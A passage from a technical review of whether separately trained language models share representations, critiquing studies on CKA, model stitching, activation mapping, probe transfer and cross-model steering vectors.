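The agreement with the theory partly results from fitting. The researchers let information fade gradually after the theoretical network had used it. They chose the rate of fading because it matched the trained models better, but the peak in the middle did not depend on that choice.

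Each layer carries forward much of what earlier layers computed, including details specific to one language. For real language, the theory also predicts that removing the part of a layer's activations that can be linearly predicted from the previous layer should leave mostly new, more abstract information. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, this remainder was more similar between English sentences and their Romanian or Polish translations than the full activations were, at most layers. But each comparison was within one model, so this test doesn't show that separately trained models share anything.

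Separate models of real languages only partly fit the theory. Zhou and colleagues found higher CKA between models of related languages, such as English and German (0.82), than between models of distant ones, such as Chinese and Arabic (0.64). Across their 36 pairs, CKA fell as the languages' syntax became more different (correlation −0.64). But CKA was nearly constant through the layers, with no clear peak in the middle. The two studies use different measures, and computing mutual k-NN on the single-language models would show whether this explains their different results.

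### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Models of the same design trained on separate texts come closest to isolating the effect of the world that all the texts describe. Zhou and colleagues' single-language models fit this description. An audit found that the non-English models' training data contained at most 0.1 per cent English text, so the high CKA between matching sentences can't depend on the models having seen the same passages.

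Zhou and colleagues also argue that the gap between matching and shuffled sentences rules out shared architecture and surface statistics as explanations, because the shuffled control uses the same models and sentences. But untrained models would show a gap too. If two English sentences both mention rain, their French translations will usually both contain "pluie". Two untrained models would place the two sentences in each language closer together because of the repeated word, and shuffling would destroy that agreement. Only a control with untrained models would show how large this effect is.

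Their results on data volume are better evidence of learning. CKA between languages rose as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models also grew, from 39 to 125 million parameters, but only in the step from 10 to 100 megabytes. CKA also rose from 5 to 10 megabytes and from 100 to 1,000, where the architecture stayed the same.

They also compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different research groups, each trained on one language. Similarity scores averaged 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones. The Chinese and English models share the Pythia design, but the Chinese model scored about the same with the English model (0.70) as with the Italian (0.70) and Portuguese (0.69) models. At this scale, a shared design seems to add little similarity, though three pairs are too few to be sure.

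A fuller experiment in one language would divide a large collection of web text into two halves with similar topics and no duplicated pages. Researchers could then train several models and compare these pairs, using debiased CKA and mutual k-NN:

| Pair | Design | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Same | Same half |
| B | Same | Different halves |
| C | Different | Same half |
| D | Different | Different halves |
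| E | Same | None |
| F | Different | None |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of shared passages, and comparing A with C would show the effect of design. Pair F would show how much similarity the prompts produce without training, and comparing E with F would show how much a shared design adds. If D scored well above F, the models would have learned something in common from separate texts.

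Even if models trained on separate halves of a dataset had similar representations, that would not show that they had learned about the same world, because the halves would still share vocabulary, grammar and ways of describing things. Training models on texts about invented worlds could separate the two explanations. One pair of models would learn the same facts from texts written in different words, and another pair would learn different facts from texts with the same words and sentence patterns. The first pair should be more similar if the similarity comes from learning about a common world, and the second if it comes from shared text statistics.

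## Does a high CKA score mean that two models compute alike?

A high CKA score means that two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. It does not imply that a simple map can turn one model's activations into activations the other can use, or that both models use the shared information to produce their answers, though readers often infer both.

Two networks can have a CKA of 1 and still produce different outputs, as the four-prompt example shows. Suppose both networks have the two-column layer $Y$, so their CKA is 1. If one network's output depends only on the topic column and the other's only on the column that separates statements from questions, their outputs agree on two of the four prompts, which is the rate expected by chance.

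Two networks can also give identical answers despite a low CKA, because later layers can cancel or ignore whatever lowered the score.

A high CKA score also does not guarantee that a linear map can accurately predict one model's representations from the other's. The two models that shared a single dominant direction had a CKA of 0.995, but a linear regression from one to the other explained only 67 per cent of the variance.

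### One function, many representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that this freedom is general in a simple kind of network. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get a hidden vector $h$, then multiplies $h$ by $W_2$ to get the output. The second matrix can cancel any invertible matrix $Q$ applied to the hidden vector:

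$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x=W_2W_1x$$

The outputs stay the same, but the dot product of two inputs' hidden vectors changes from $h_i^{\top}h_j$ to $h_i^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,h_j$. This changes the table of similarities used to compute CKA unless $Q$ acts on the hidden vectors as a rotation or reflection.

Braun and colleagues describe every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task with the least possible error. In these solutions, the hidden layer may also carry information irrelevant to the task, provided that $W_2$ ignores it or cancels it out. They could therefore choose weights for which the hidden vectors, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The network still did its task of placing items in a hierarchy, but the similarities between its hidden vectors no longer reflected that hierarchy.

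Two networks can also have the same hidden-layer activations but compute different functions, because changing $W_2$ alone can alter the function without affecting the hidden layer. In simulations, Braun and colleagues found that how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution each network used, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

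If representations are this free, we need a reason why trained networks should ever resemble one another. Braun and colleagues find one in robustness to noise in the weights. Up to constants, such noise adds the following to the expected error:

$$\lVert H\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

where $H$ contains the hidden vectors of all the inputs. Large hidden vectors amplify errors in $W_2$, and large entries in $W_2$ amplify errors in $W_1$. Suppose that both terms equal 1. Tripling the hidden vectors and dividing $W_2$ by three leaves the output unchanged but raises the sum from 2 to 9.11. The solutions with the smallest sum all have the same table of similarities, which the training data fully determine. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not single out one table, and neither does good performance on new data.

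This suggests that models may also be similar because training methods that favour small weights push them towards the same arrangement. The proof covers only two-layer linear networks, but Braun and colleagues extended the main point to a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They moved the hidden vectors of 1,024 images into the shape of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They constructed these cases deliberately, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

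### Joining two models

Model stitching tests whether one network can work with another's activations. Brown and colleagues did this with small language models in five steps:

1. Keep the first model's layers up to some depth and discard the rest.
2. Keep the second model's layers after the same depth and discard the earlier ones.
3. Insert a small trainable layer between the two parts. This stitching layer applies a linear map and a shift, along with a normalization step.
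4. Train only the stitching layer to predict the next token, with all the original weights frozen.
5. Measure how much worse the joined model predicts text than an intact one.

If the penalty is small, the first model's activations contain the information that the second model's later layers need, and a simple map can convert it into a form those layers can use. CKA is calculated without using those later layers.

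Brown and colleagues stitched models with three and four layers that differed in their activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer. Some used GeLU, a common choice, and others used SoLU, which shrinks small values and amplifies large ones to make individual units easier to interpret. At every depth, feeding SoLU activations into a GeLU model hurt performance more than feeding GeLU activations into a SoLU model. The researchers suggest that the GeLU representations may contain more information useful for prediction. CKA cannot show this difference because it gives the same score whichever model comes first.

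The two directions also have different receiving models, which complicates this explanation. As a control, Brown and colleagues stitched each model to itself, where a perfect stitching layer would change nothing and cause no penalty. SoLU models had a smaller penalty than GeLU models even in this control, so they seem easier to stitch.

The example penalties below are invented, but their order is the one that Brown and colleagues report.

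| First model | Into GeLU | Into SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| SoLU | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Putting a SoLU model's early layers into a GeLU model gives a penalty 0.10 larger than the reverse swap. But when each receiving model is compared with its own intact version, the penalty is only 0.20 for the GeLU model and 0.30 for the SoLU model, so the asymmetry would point the other way. This comparison would be a better test of which representation holds more information.

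CKA and stitching can also agree. Brown and colleagues examined copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned on the sentence-pair task MNLI. The copies did almost equally well on MNLI, but some relied on grammar, while others relied on how many words the sentences shared and so failed on a special test set. Brown and colleagues joined copies directly, without a trained layer. Joining them within the first three-quarters of the network hardly reduced accuracy. After that, joining copies of different kinds reduced accuracy a good deal, while joining two of the same kind did not. CKA on ordinary MNLI sentences separated the two kinds in the same late layers. So CKA can reveal a difference in how models solve a task, at least when they start from the same weights and someone already knows which models to compare.

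### Reading one model through another's output head

*Ventriloquist LLMs* joins models from different developers only at their final hidden vectors. It fits a linear map from one model's vectors to another's, then uses the second model's frozen output head to choose the next token. The table shows accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model that processes the question | Output head | Its accuracy with its own head | Accuracy with the other head |
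|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 28% |

Accuracy depends mainly on the model that processes the question. Qwen stays accurate when paired with Llama's head, and giving a weaker model Qwen's head does not make up for its weakness. This makes sense if the first model has already computed the answer and the other model's head only converts it into a token.

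The paper finds that this compatibility appears only in the last one or two layers and concludes that it concerns the models' outputs, not shared reasoning. That is a reasonable interpretation of the success in the last layers, but the failure at earlier layers is harder to interpret. If vectors mapped from a middle layer also go straight to an output head, they may fail because that layer's prediction is unfinished, even if the other model's middle layers could have used them.

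### From a weak CKA score to a useful map

A small forum study from 2026, by a single author new to the field, measured CKA between families and then tested whether the similarity was useful. It compared six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The study computed debiased CKA on 10,000 prompts at nine relative depths in each model, which gives 81 scores for each pair of models.

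| Pair | Highest CKA | Mean CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and Pythia-2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |

None of 500 shuffles of the prompts matched the real scores, so the similarity between families is weak but not due to chance.

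The author tested whether a probe trained on one model's activations also works on another's. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property of a text from a model's activations. A linear map fitted on general text translated the other model's activations for the probe. Between the two Llama models, a probe that detects sports news was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 98.6 per cent for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Between Gemma and Qwen, accuracy was 71 per cent for sports news, 64 per cent for toxic language and 50 per cent, the chance level, for sentiment.

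Maps fitted on the sports-news texts should have worked better than the general map, but they scored 50 per cent between Gemma and Qwen. They may have been poorly fitted. If so, the general map's scores between families could also understate what the models share.

In a test on next-token prediction, a probe on Gemma chose the right token 67 per cent of the time and a probe on Qwen 75 per cent. If they had been predicting the same next word of the same texts, both would have been right at least 42 per cent of the time. But the study reports only 10 per cent agreement between the two models before any mapping. The most likely reason is that the positions did not match, as happens when a researcher cuts texts at a fixed number of tokens and the tokenizers differ. The mapped probe's accuracy of 5 per cent is therefore weak evidence about the models' activations.

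If the CKA scores used the same token positions, they would be too low between families. The scores for the two Llama models would not be affected, because those models share a tokenizer. The study is therefore better evidence that mapping works within a family than that it fails between families.

### Injecting activations into a running model

Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether activations from one model could change the text another generates, using three decoder-only models (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and the encoder of FLAN-T5.

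At the middle layers, CKA ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 among the three decoder-only models and was at most 0.11 between them and FLAN-T5. The mutual k-NN ranges overlapped, with scores of 0.19 to 0.43 among the decoder-only models and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5.

Next, a small neural network learned to map one model's middle-layer vectors to another's. The mapping was tested on 20 new questions. It succeeded on a question if the mapped vector was closer to the target model's own vector for that question than to its vectors for the other 19. It succeeded on 9 or 10 of the 20 questions for each decoder-only pair, but on only one from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, as expected by chance. CKA was the better guide here, but Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, which had the lowest CKA, were also the only pair in the mapping test that was not decoder-only.

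In the last test, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the target model the prompt "Answer:", replaced its middle-layer vector at the final position with a mapped one, and let it write 25 tokens. The injection counted as a success if the resulting text was closer to the source question than to the other 19, as measured by the target's own activations.

| Source and target | Questions matched by the mapped vector | Successful injections | Successes with the wrong question's vector |
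|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Mistral's activations were as easy to predict as Phi-3's, but injecting the predictions had no measurable effect on the text Mistral generated. An accurate map between two models' activations therefore doesn't guarantee that injecting its predictions will affect the target model's output. The lack of effect may be due to the method as much as the models, since replacing a single vector may be too weak an intervention for Mistral, or the chosen layer may have been the wrong one.

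The success with Phi-3 is also fragile. Its p-value is 0.047 after correction for three comparisons, and the 30 trials are ten questions repeated three times each, so as few as three questions could account for all seven successes. The transferred information was fairly general. For example, when the source question asked for the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

### Do models share an encoding but reason differently?

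Usama and Chang argue that language models encode inputs similarly but compute answers differently. They base this on the same 14 models and 800 problems they used in their work on difficulty.

Researchers trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then divided each model at the first layer where a probe did better than chance. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 model pairs.

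The low score is hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the same paper reports for deep layers. If even a third of the later layers scored 0.917, the average across all the later layers would be at least 0.306. The two figures are compatible only if most of the "deep" layers come before the dividing point, or if the calculations differ in some other way. In the first case, the score would fall only in the last few layers, where each model prepares a prediction in its own vocabulary.

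Usama and Chang call the fall a "generation gap", but they took all the activations at the last input token, before the models had generated anything. The dividing point is also not necessarily where a model's answer is determined, because a probe might predict success from signs that a problem is easy.

A fall in CKA cannot show that two models reason differently. Usama and Chang cite a proof by Braun and colleagues to argue that models with similar representations need not compute similar functions, but the proof also shows that models can compute the same function with dissimilar representations. A few large directions that only one model has can also lower CKA sharply. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, a linear map between model families worked in the final layers, where the models should have diverged.

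Usama and Chang also applied each model's probe to the other models. The models differ in width, so this requires converting between their activations, and the result depends on how well the conversion works. The transferred probes were right 66 per cent of the time. Shuffled labels gave 55 per cent. Always guessing the more common outcome is a better baseline and gave 62.9 per cent, so the gain is about 3 percentage points, or 25 problems in 800.

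The probes could produce a gain of that size just by detecting which benchmark a problem comes from. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of the problems in one benchmark and 40 per cent in another of equal size. Always guessing "correct" would be right 55 per cent of the time. Guessing "correct" for the first benchmark and "incorrect" for the second would be right 65 per cent of the time, without any information about individual problems. Testing the probes on each benchmark separately would rule this out.

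To find out whether the models use this information, Usama and Chang removed (ablated) the directions the probes relied on and counted how many answers changed. On the only five problems that all 14 models had solved, ablation changed 1.5 per cent of answers, or about one answer out of at most 70. On a larger set, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, it changed between 3 and 7 per cent of answers, with a mean of 5.5 per cent.

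They conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. However, information about whether an answer will be right differs from the information needed to produce it. A direction that tracks difficulty could help a probe predict correctness without contributing to the answer. Removing that direction would then change little, even if the models solved every problem in the same way.

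The results therefore give little support to the idea that the models share an encoding but reason differently. They show that CKA fell somewhere late in these models and that removing a few directions rarely changed their answers. Testing whether shared information contributes to the answers would require removing the directions that two models have in common and comparing the effect with that of removing random directions.

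### Moving concepts between models

*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that models can use each other's representations. It studies steering vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for a concept. A steering vector for happiness is the average difference between the activations for prompts such as "Pretend you're happy" and those for prompts such as "Pretend you're sad". Adding this vector to the model's activations while it writes makes the text more cheerful.

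Huang and colleagues took steering vectors for eleven concepts from chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used a linear map to transfer them from each model to the other two. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to none of the test requests without steering, but Qwen2's vector raised the share to 96 per cent, the same as Llama-2's own vector did. With a random map or no map, the models' answers to two-choice questions moved towards chance.

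Huang and colleagues count only 4 failures in 216 cases. In 10 of the 108 transfers in their main table, the score moved away from the concept. But the target's own vector had also failed in all ten, so the transfer itself did not cause these failures.

There is a more serious problem with these results. Huang and colleagues fitted the map $T$ on the same texts that define the concept. Let $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ be the source model's activations for the $i$-th pair of texts, written as rows, and $b_i^{+}$ and $b_i^{-}$ the target's. If there are fewer texts than the source model has dimensions, the map can generally fit them exactly, so that $a_i^{+}T=b_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}T=b_i^{-}$. The transferred vector for $N$ pairs is then

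$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i^{+}-a_i^{-})\,T=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(b_i^{+}-b_i^{-})$$

which is the target's own steering vector. This would happen even if the source activations were random numbers, so success would not show that the models have anything in common. Some of the results look like this. On survival instinct, for example, Llama-2's score was 60.00 with its own vector and 59.95 and 59.97 with the transferred ones. The control with a random map does not address the problem, because that map uses nothing from the target model.

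A second experiment fitted the map on texts about one concept and used it to transfer another, so the map could not contain the answer in advance. Transfer became less reliable but often still worked. The score moved away from the concept in 22 of the 108 published cases (Huang and colleagues count 17 in 216). Harmful answers rose from at most 4 per cent without steering to between 32 and 94 per cent, compared with 88 to 98 per cent when the map came from the same concept. The texts for different concepts share a format, which may help the transfer.

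This is good evidence that the three models encode some concepts in related ways and that a transferred direction can change what a model writes. It is less clear whether the models use these directions alike when nobody intervenes. Adding a large vector shows that later layers respond to it, but not how much they rely on that direction for ordinary prompts. To find that out, a researcher would have to remove the matching direction from both models and check whether the same answers change in each.
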